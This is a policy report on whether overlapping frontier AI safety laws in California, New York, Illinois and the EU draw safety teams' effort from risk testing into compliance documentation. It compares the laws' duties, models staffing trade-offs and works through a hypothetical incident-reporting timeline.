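# Do overlapping AI rulebooks shift safety effort from reducing risk to documenting compliance?

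## The question and the rulebooks it concerns

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers call them frontier developers and usually identify them by the computation used to train a model and the company's yearly revenue. Until 2025 these companies mostly set their own safety rules. They now also have to follow rules from California and the European Union, and rules from New York and Illinois will apply from the start of 2027. These rules overlap a great deal but are not identical.

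A developer covered by both California's and the EU's rules must describe the same tests to each authority in that authority's terms. If it tests whether a model can break into computer systems on its own before release, the result belongs under autonomous cyberattacks in its California paperwork and under cyber offence in its European paperwork, a heading that does not depend on the model acting alone. Kodama and Chen (2026) set out the two lists of risks in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff. The lists differ in other ways too. California has a separate entry for models that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft by themselves, and the EU list has an entry for harmful manipulation, which California's lacks.

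Writing all these descriptions takes time, which may come from the work that makes models safer. But it may also be necessary to get every developer to do things that only the careful ones did before.

### Two kinds of work

In this report, a rulebook is any text on AI safety that a developer must follow or has promised to follow, whether a law, a code of practice, a standard or the developer's own policy.

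Substance work changes the risk itself. Examples include testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent and withholding its release if so, letting fewer employees copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it), and finding and fixing the fault behind an incident.

Mapping work means showing how existing practice meets each rulebook. A lawyer does it when deciding whether an intrusion was a "critical safety incident" under California's rules, a "serious incident" under the EU's, or both. Staff do it when they condense a finished risk assessment into the summary that large developers send, normally every three months, to California's Office of Emergency Services. A developer that declines to sign the EU's Code of Practice, as Meta did, still has to show that it complies with the law behind the Code. The European Commission's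 guidelines suggest a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with the Code's, which is an unusually pure example of mapping work. In the same passage, which Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information.

A crosswalk is a table that matches rulebooks to one another or to a shared list of duties. Some crosswalks are already available. *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists signed state laws in rows and duties such as incident reporting and third-party review in columns.

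The line between the two kinds of work is blurred. Suppose a company has built its testing around California's list and, while filling in the EU's, finds that nobody has tested for harmful manipulation. Filling in the form was mapping work, but it exposed a risk. Incident reports can have the same effect, because the Code requires them to include a root cause analysis and the corrective measures, and nobody can write a good one without investigating. Conversely, a team might rerun a test it already understands only because a second rulebook sets a slightly different threshold. If the team learns nothing from the rerun, the work is effectively mapping, even though it is called testing. A rough way to sort such cases is to ask whether the risk would be any different if nobody had done the work, though that may not be clear until much later.

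### The rulebooks in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the oldest American frontier AI law. It applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model or have begun a training run of that size. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, and they must follow it or face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

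New York enacted its RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that narrowed the law to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen consider it close to California's law, except that it has a more detailed framework and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

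Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The law closely follows the other two on transparency and adds mandatory third-party audits from 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and that New York has already opened registration for the companies its own law covers. In September, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed further bills on chatbots and independent audits.

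The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's, though the European AI Office can grant waivers. The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign and then use to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Commission has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025, and enforcement begins in August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen.

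The remaining rulebooks started out voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to publish frameworks for severe risks. The US standards agency, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. ISO 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. Developers also have their own policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, some of which predate every law on this list. California can now fine a large developer for breaking the promises in a framework it publishes under SB 53.

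Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. A bipartisan draft would block state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

### How many state laws there are

Readers who follow this debate will see much bigger numbers than three. Perhaps the most careful recent count is in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Brennen (2026), who directs a New York University centre that reviews state technology policy every year. Brennen found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025.

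Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of bills or cover a longer period. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) reports the National Conference of State Legislatures' totals for 2026 as 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for paying clients, counted 1,208 bills and 145 laws for 2025. Its total is so large because, according to the method note in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, it counts bills on study committees, education budgets, self-driving cars and facial recognition as "AI-related". The Consumer Federation of America (2025), a consumer group disputing deregulation advocates' talk of a thousand bills, cited a tracker limited to general rules for private companies, which listed 56 bills, 6 of them passed.

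Very little of this is about catastrophic risk. According to Brennen, Illinois was the only state about to enact a full frontier law in 2026, while Connecticut adopted only one part of such a law, whistleblower protection. A company like OpenAI also runs a consumer chatbot, and states passed 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of the year. Those laws surely occupy its lawyers, but they probably require much less of the people who test models for help with biological weapons. So the headline totals are a poor guide to the rules a frontier safety team faces, which are three similar state laws, one European regime and many voluntary texts.

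### Crowding out or a common floor

Crowding out occurs when an increase in work on documenting compliance causes a decrease in work on reducing risk. One reason to expect it is that few people understand a model's dangers well enough to test for them, and those same people have to answer regulators' questions, which are worded differently in every new rulebook.

This argument draws heavily on claims by industry groups and others who want a single federal standard. At a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that states could define AI products differently. He also said that online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate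 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In a press release that day, CCIA similarly complained that companies operating across state lines face varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards, which can raise their compliance costs (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

CCIA represents the companies that would pay those costs, so its complaint calls for caution, though it may still be right. More importantly, the complaint is about cost, legal uncertainty and slower innovation. The association did not argue in either place for the hypothesis that safety teams test less because they file more. A company with billions in revenue could pay for the extra filings from its marketing budget, and then the rules would be expensive without making anyone less safe.

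The rival hypothesis is that overlapping rulebooks create a common floor of practices that every covered developer carries out because the rulebooks agree on them. Legislators behind state bills and supporters of layered oversight tend to favour this view. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, has a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He told the same panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can build on. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

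Butler accepted that a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard, and Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so neither was defending fifty incompatible regimes. Fiefia's concession matters because such risks are the main subject of the frontier laws.

The frontier laws give some support to the idea of a floor. Engine generally complains that state AI rules are inconsistent, but it acknowledges that California, New York and Illinois now share a template. It worries that rules written for large companies will end up burdening the startups that build on their models. OpenAI had opposed earlier bills like these but endorsed the Illinois one, describing it as a sort of reverse federalism in which a few large states set the standard for the whole market. So companies and legislators aren't always on opposite sides. But Engine is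 describing similarity between the texts of the laws, and the laws could share requirements without changing what companies do.

Both hypotheses could also be true. A developer with weak practices might improve to meet the required minimum, while a developer already above it might spend time on forms that it would otherwise have spent on testing.

### What evidence could tell them apart

The amount of paperwork can't show which hypothesis is right, because it would increase under both. In an invented example, ten safety testers work a combined 400 hours a week and spend 20 of those hours on filings, which leaves 380 for testing. A new rulebook adds 80 hours of filing a week. If the testers do the extra filing themselves, testing drops to 300 hours, which is crowding out. If the company hires two compliance officers to do it instead, testing stays at 380. An outsider would see the same 100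 hours' worth of documents in both cases.

Staff time would be better evidence, provided it covers the right people. The relevant measure is total hours spent on substance work before and after a rulebook is introduced. The share of a company's safety budget spent on compliance can mislead, since it rises in both versions of the example. Total hours can mislead too, because a tester who spends fewer hours on better-chosen tests may reduce risk more.

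Evidence for the common floor would be a practice that a developer adopted only because of a law. For example, the Code of Practice recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release. If a signatory used to allow one week, moved to four after signing, and gave the Code as its reason, that would be some evidence. If it had always allowed four weeks, citing the Code in its documents would not be evidence. Developers had published safety policies before the laws came, so a practice that looks like compliance may predate them. Comparing companies that a rule covers with companies it doesn't would help, but there are few frontier developers and most of them fall under the same rules. Even Meta, which did not sign the Code, is subject to the AI Act.

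The best evidence would be measured outcomes, such as fewer thefts of model weights or fewer dangerous answers when outsiders test a released model. The catastrophes that the laws aim to prevent are too rare to count. Lesser incidents are more common, but a reporting duty changes how many come to light, so the official total could rise even as models got safer. The record is also short, because California's law is less than a year old and New York's has not taken effect. Banks and companies that handle personal data have faced overlapping rules long enough for researchers to measure some of the effects.

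## How an added rulebook could drain safety work or strengthen it

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives economists' standard account of why people neglect one part of a job when another part is rewarded. It studies workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers paid this way would drill the basic skills in the exam and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and the paper works out when that would happen.

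A safety team under a new rulebook is in a similar position. A regulator can easily see whether a filing arrived on time and covers every clause, but has much more difficulty telling whether the testers looked hard for dangerous abilities.

### How reward for one task draws effort from another

In the simplest version, an employee divides effort between filing, which is measured, and testing, which is not. Pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus of *a* for each unit of filing. The employee picks the mix that leaves the most pay after subtracting the burden of the work, valued in money. Testing earns no bonus, so the employee tests only up to the point where a further hour would be a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly, which is surely true of many who choose a job in safety.

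When the employer raises the bonus, the employee files more. If filing and testing draw on the same hours and energy, the extra filing makes each hour of testing more tiresome, so the employee tests less. Each added hour of filing removes C₁₂/C₂₂ hours of testing, where C₁₂ is how much an extra hour of filing adds to the burden of a further hour of testing, and C₂₂ is how much an extra hour of testing adds to that same burden.

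An employer who understands this will set the bonus at

a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of another hour of filing and another hour of testing. The numerator is the value of an hour's filing minus the value of the testing it displaces. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) or the employee dislikes uncertain pay (r). C₁₁ is the filing equivalent of C₂₂. As an invented example, suppose an hour of filing is worth 1, an hour of testing is worth 3, and each hour of filing displaces half an hour of testing. The numerator is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the employer would do best to penalise filing, even though filing has some value.

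In the extreme case, the employee cares only about total hours, and each hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other. A flat salary is then best if the unmeasured task is essential. People on a flat salary will work a normal week and divide it however the employer asks, but if one task earns a bonus, they will spend all their time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would meet the deadline but skimp on the care and advice that no contract can specify.

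The multitask model probably overstates the drain on safety work, because regulators don't pay commissions. A fine for a missing report gives a developer no reason to write more reports than the law requires, so it can file those and go back to testing. The model overstates the drain less where nobody knows how much documentation is enough, because a nervous legal department will then keep adding more.

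Filing doesn't crowd out testing if doing one makes the other easier. Someone who has just written a root cause analysis for a regulator may find it easier to test for the same fault elsewhere. C₁₂ is then negative, and a reward for filing increases testing too. The public may also value good tests more when they come with good records, and vice versa, but that doesn't make C₁₂ negative because it doesn't make either one quicker to produce.

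The other solution is to give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should never make both responsible for the same task. One should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the hardest to measure, with weak rewards. At an AI company, this would mean a compliance office responsible for deadlines and testers who have no filing targets. They warn that their model overstates how freely an employer can sort tasks this way, since a worker can always trade care for speed within a single piece of work. Risk assessments have a similar problem, because a compliance officer can't describe a test properly without taking up the time of the person who ran it.

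### What safety departments do all day

Organisations can drift towards paperwork even when nobody earns a bonus for it. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argued that political demands for accountability had led organisations to formalise their work so that auditors could check it. Power also argued that audits bring their own values and often harm the organisations they examine in unintended ways. An AI developer under this pressure might prefer tests that leave a tidy record over tests that are more likely to find something. Power's thesis is broad and is not a measurement. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) responds to criticisms of it, including over how such effects persist, with a later model of how audit trails shape organisations.

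In their research on workplace accidents, Rae and Provan (2019, *Safety work versus the safety of work*) distinguish the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to demonstrate, so organisations present evidence of the activities instead. Rae and Provan still see value in the activities, because a company that couldn't convince outsiders it was doing enough would be unable to carry on its business. Mapping work has this kind of value too, since a developer has to satisfy regulators to keep selling in their markets.

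Rae and Provan's distinction differs slightly from the one between substance work and mapping work. They would count testing an AI model as "safety work", and testing makes nobody safer until someone acts on the result.

In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher spent more than 240 hours observing. They sorted the work into four kinds: demonstrating safety to others, social activity, administration, and physical changes that reduce risk. They reported an absence of work directed at reducing risks to workers, and the professionals often couldn't say what a task was for. The sample was small, and the study can't show that regulation was to blame because it didn't compare these professionals with similar ones under fewer rules.

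Provan and colleagues call safety activity that doesn't make operations safer "safety clutter". In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk for Queensland's workplace safety regulator, Provan (2020) described a mine whose managers were pleased with its risk cards, which workers fill in before starting a job. When Provan asked how they knew the cards worked, the managers said that people filled them in. They then checked a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that named a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, and the worker used it anyway because the job needed doing.

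In the newest field study, *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three focus groups of about seven hours each with 29 construction safety experts. One researcher also spent about 200 hours shadowing crews on 11 building sites. A supervisor described a crew that heard about the same heat hazard, for the same task, in three meetings on one day. Others complained that managers add requirements after an accident without asking why the existing ones failed. Raheemy and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and list three ways clutter builds up: duplicating an activity, applying a rule where it isn't relevant, and specifying a simple practice in too much detail. They cite overlapping regulations as one of the causes.

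Nearly all of this evidence is testimony about which activities feel useless. Raheemy and colleagues did not test whether the activities worked, and they say that more evidence is needed to show that clutter causes serious injuries. They found that the same activity can be clutter in one company and useful in another, depending on how people carry it out. So an AI developer that wanted to cut its paperwork would have to look at how people use each form.

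The claim closest to crowding out comes from *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors. Rae said that organisations have limited attention for safety, so dividing it between proving compliance and managing the risk is a "zero-sum game". He and Provan had seen supervisors go from spending all day with their crews to spending half of it preparing the next day's paperwork. When a new law on industrial manslaughter arrives, Rae said, the safety team's entire job becomes documenting the company's response. These are recollections by two critics of safety paperwork, one of whom runs a consultancy in the field, but they describe people who manage the risk losing hours to an added rulebook.

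Rae also mentioned industries, mostly ones centred on design, where one team manages compliance and another manages safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this separation, but Rae saw it as a warning that regulators were becoming irrelevant to what keeps people safe. I think both are right, and both points apply to AI. Keeping testers away from the filings protects their time for testing, but it also makes it easier for a company to satisfy a new rule without changing anything its testers do. When that happens, the rule does nothing to raise the minimum standard of safety across companies.

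Fewer laws might not bring much relief either. Rae said that where regulators step back, businesses and standards bodies start to demand their own audits. He considered the audits for government construction contracts in Australia stricter than the state regulators, but only in bureaucratic terms.

### A team of fifty under four rulebooks

The way a company organises its mapping work affects how many people it has left for substantive safety work. In an invented example, a developer has 50 people on its safety team and must follow four rulebooks. If it handles each rulebook separately, with two people working full time on each, mapping takes eight people and leaves 42 for substantive work. If it instead keeps one list of all its safety measures and matches each rulebook to that list, three people maintain the list and each rulebook takes half of one person's time. Mapping then takes the equivalent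 of five people and leaves 45.

| Rulebooks | Staff if mapped separately | Staff with a shared list | Crosswalks if matched in pairs | Crosswalks to a shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |

A fifth rulebook requires two more people under the first arrangement and half of one person's time under the second. The shared list takes more work than it saves for a company with one rulebook, and about as much as it saves for a company with two.

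The last two columns concern a company that wants to reuse its answers by matching rulebooks directly to one another. With five rulebooks, the first needs a crosswalk to each of the other four, the second to the remaining three, and so on, for a total of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. In general, *n* rulebooks need n(n − 1)/2 pairwise crosswalks, but only *n* crosswalks to a shared list. When one of five rulebooks changes, the company has to revise four pairwise crosswalks, or one if it uses a shared list.

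Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, proposes a shared list of this kind for the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO 42001. A single set of records on a medical AI system's robustness, for example, would serve all three. Dhiman also points out where the matching fails. An ISO certificate shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but it doesn't show that a particular system meets the Act. The Act classes some systems as high-risk because their use is on a list, while a NIST-style assessment of the same systems might find only modest risk, and the company has to keep both results. The proposal is conceptual, and Dhiman leaves measuring the effort saved to future work. So the example's figure of half a person per rulebook could easily be too low.

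### What the fifth rulebook has to achieve

As long as the duties in different rulebooks are compatible, the strictest requirement on each practice is the one that binds. A company that meets New York's deadline for incident reports, for example, will generally meet California's longer one too. A fifth rulebook therefore raises the requirements only if it is stricter than the other four on at least one practice. Even then, it changes behaviour only at companies that weren't already doing what it requires.

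The new rulebook lowers risk overall if

G > H × V

where G is the risk reduction from the raised requirement, after allowing for the effort of carrying it out, H is the number of people who move from substance work to mapping work, and V is the risk reduction each of them would otherwise have achieved. Suppose one person on the team removes one unit of risk a year, so that V is 1. A fifth rulebook then has to be worth more than 2 units if the company maps it separately, but only more than 0.5 with a shared list. A rule worth 1 unit would make the first company less safe and the second one safer.

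V varies from person to person. A sensible manager would give the filings to the people whose other work matters least, but they may not understand the tests well enough to describe them.

The net effect can also differ between one company and the whole industry. If only one of five developers of this size falls short of the new requirement, it gains 6 units by catching up and the other four gain nothing. With separate mapping, the five together lose 10 units, which leaves the industry 4 worse off. With shared lists, they lose 2.5, which leaves it 3.5 better off. The four companies that already met the requirement would be right to complain in both cases, because they lose units and gain nothing.

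All of this assumes that the team stays at 50. If the company using separate mapping hires two compliance officers for the fifth rulebook, H is zero and any gain is worth having, leaving aside the cost of hiring them. But if each of the 42 people on substance work spends one hour of a 40-hour week answering the new officers' questions, the company still loses about one full-time person's work, half of what it hired the two officers to protect.

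Much also depends on how the fifth rulebook differs from the first four. If it asks for the same things (redundancy), it takes half of one person's time with a shared list and achieves almost nothing. If it asks for different things (inconsistency), the list may save little, because someone has to work out each difference. A rulebook that needs two people with or without the list may still be worthwhile if answering its unfamiliar questions reveals a risk that nobody had tested for. Contradictory duties are worse, because a company can't satisfy both authorities by meeting the strictest requirement when one demands data that the other forbids it to collect. Researchers have measured what such conflicts cost companies with several regulators.

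The effect also depends on whether anyone checks the testing itself. Suppose the new requirement would be worth 3 units if the company carried it out fully. If the regulator only reads documents, it might get a fifth of that, or 0.6 units. The company would then have a net loss of 1.4 units with separate mapping and a negligible gain of 0.1 with a shared list. If outside experts inspect the testing, the company might achieve the full 3 units but need one more person to deal with the inspectors. It would then break even with separate mapping and gain 1.5 units with a shared list.

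Strong verification also weakens the original argument for crowding out, which assumes that testing can't be measured. Once an outsider can judge the quality of the tests, an authority can reward good testing or penalise bad testing. An audit that only checks whether the forms exist doesn't make this possible. Provan and Rae described work crews whose apprentice fills in the risk form in the truck while the others set up the job. Everyone then initials it, and an auditor would find a complete set of forms.

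### What each account predicts

If added rulebooks crowd out safety work, testing hours should fall most at companies where the same few people handle both testing and compliance filings, and which can't hire more. A shared list, like the one banks use for cybersecurity, should reduce the work each additional rulebook requires. That helps safety only if the company puts the hours saved back into safety work, and it could cut jobs instead.

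If overlapping rulebooks create a common minimum standard, safety practice should improve mainly at companies that used to fall short of the strictest rulebook. It should also improve more where outsiders inspect companies' practices than where they review companies' documents. If companies that already met the strictest rulebook improved just as much, something else probably caused the improvement.

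## What the frontier AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU require

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share much of their wording, so for most duties New York and Illinois add another recipient for the same document without raising the standard. The main exceptions are the shorter deadlines for incident reports in New York and Illinois and the annual audits in Illinois. The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the state laws on most subjects.

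### The duties side by side

The shared wording starts with the definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat this definition almost word for word.

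| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 10^26 training operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10^25 training operations | Stricter in the EU |
| Risks | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | Same | Same | Weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Same in the states, partly different in the EU |
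| Safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten, from 2028 | Framework with criteria for acceptable risk | Stricter in the EU |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Sent to the AI Office before release | Stricter in the EU, except on format |
| Outside checks | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Same | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation of most new models | Stricter in Illinois and the EU |
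| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, to two authorities | 2 to 15 days, with follow-ups | Strictest place depends on the harm |
| Security of model weights | Describe own practices and follow them | Same | Same | Must protect against insiders and non-state thieves | Stricter in the EU |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and an anonymous channel | Nothing in the act | Same as California | No retaliation, yearly notice | Weakest in New York |
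| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | None, but the AI Office is notified of the framework | Stricter in Illinois |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Stricter in the EU |

A developer can comply with all of these duties at once. Where the duties overlap, they mostly repeat one another, though the American and European definitions are somewhat inconsistent.

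The frameworks that the states require developers to write must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased weights. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York changed this to require that the developer describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, and Illinois went back to California's wording. No state sets the danger threshold or names a test that a model must pass. The developer writes its own promises and can weaken one later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

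Signatories to the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) have to set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. They choose the criteria themselves, so a company could set lenient ones, but they must notify the AI Office of their framework and send the office a report on each model before release. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act.

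One document per model is usually enough for all three states. Their laws accept the required information as part of a system card, the long account of a new model's abilities and risks that developers already publish. Reporting risks from internal use is more repetitive. A developer on the normal schedule would send the same four quarterly summaries to three state offices, making twelve filings a year.

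Registration is administrative work with almost no safety content. New York and Illinois require a large developer to list its addresses, its major owners and three contact people, and to pay a share of the regulator's costs. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

Illinois and the EU both call for outside reviewers, but the reviewers check different things. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company obeys the law and follows its own framework. Under the EU's Code, as Kodama and Chen explain, outside evaluators test the model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A developer subject to both therefore can't use one engagement to satisfy both, although the auditor could read the evaluators' results.

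The penalties differ far more than the duties. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum EU fine for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue is 3% of that revenue, or $300 million. That is 100 times the maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The state fines for breaking the safety rules also apply only to large developers. A company that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold but has less than $500 million in annual revenue must report incidents, but the state frontier laws set no fine for failing to report them.

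Training compute is an imperfect guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, wrote in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded California's compute threshold. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, though US government tests had indicated that they were far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after.

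### What happens when someone steals a model

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has signed the Code and sells its model in all four jurisdictions. On Monday, March 1, 2027, it discovers that an outsider has copied the model's weights. As far as it knows, nobody has been hurt.

A developer whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft to California, New York or Illinois unless it results in death or bodily injury, because only then do their laws count it as a "critical safety incident". The EU's Code of Practice treats the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer must report it to the European AI Office within five days.

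On March 15 the company learns that the thieves have used the model to shut down a hospital's computers in France, and that a patient has died. All three state laws now apply, since none limits the reporting duty to injuries within the state. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. If more people are in imminent danger, all three also require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, and one call could probably satisfy all three 24-hour requirements.

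| Deadline | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | European AI Office | Theft of weights, 5 days |
| March 16 | Police or a public safety agency | Imminent danger, 24 hours |
| March 17 | European AI Office | Disruption of critical infrastructure, 2 days |
| March 18 | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Theft leading to death, 72 hours |
| March 18 | Illinois's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | Theft leading to death, 72 hours |
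| March 30 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Theft leading to death, 15 days |

The Code sets a separate ten-day deadline for reporting a death, but the company can cover the death in the March 17 report. It must then send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If it resolves the incident on April 26, it will have sent one update and will have until June 25 to send the final report.

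That makes eight reports to six recipients. The three state reports are nearly identical. California and New York require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Illinois lists the first three for the developer's report and includes the fourth in its reporting form. Because the states' definitions match, the same explanation of why the event qualifies should work in all three. The company can write one page and send it to all three states on the third day, which is twelve days before California's deadline.

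The European reports take more work. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, they cover a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The duplicated state reports in the example are short, so the largest reporting burden comes from the European reports, which are also the closest to the work of reducing risk.

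Deciding whether an event counts as an incident is the harder part of the mapping. A lawyer might argue that the patient's death resulted from the hackers' decisions and not from the theft. If the hackers had emptied bank accounts without injuring anyone, the theft of the weights would not have met the states' definition. California's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident to include stolen weights that cause property damage, but its reporting chapter does not.

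The first deadlines also come while security staff are still trying to contain the attack. Writing a short statement shouldn't distract them much, but arguing with lawyers about causation might.

### How the state laws came to match

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists the group's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, which became the core of SB 53. The newsletter calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as much narrower in its September review.

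New York's law was originally quite different from California's. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. The amendment introduced in January 2026 brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to *The new frontier*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. It replaced the original article with a new one written mostly in California's language, but kept the original 72-hour deadline.

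Illinois then took its whistleblower rules from California and its reporting deadline, penalties and registration from New York, and added the audits. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill stalled in April 2025 but moved quickly after its sponsor filed a new amendment on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House approved it 110 to 0 on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

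Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws are converging. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois act as part of an emerging common model for state regulation, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an addition to an emerging patchwork. For most duties, the texts of the laws support the first view, but the requirements could still diverge. New York's new office can write its own rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident. Courts in the three states could also interpret the same wording differently. All three laws would let a developer follow an approved federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, but none accepts a report made to another state.

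This approach may spread further. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes signs of a consensus around publishing and following safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three enacted laws.

### Whether the floor is rising

The minimum standard for developers operating across states appears to be rising. Since September 2025, each new state law has been at least as strict as California's on most duties. A developer that follows the strictest state rule on each duty will have to report incidents in a fifth of the time California allows and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit. The Illinois law by itself requires this audit of any large developer that operates there.

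But it is rising from a lower starting point than legislators originally chose. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to put safeguards against such a risk in place and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their safety tests. State officials could demand a company's safety protocol with almost no redactions. The amendment removed all of these provisions and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

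The original act also required developers to report more kinds of incidents. It covered stolen weights, a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. In the invented theft, New York would probably have learned of the stolen weights by March 4, while there was still time to warn hospitals. Under the amended act, it learns of them two weeks later, after the patient has died.

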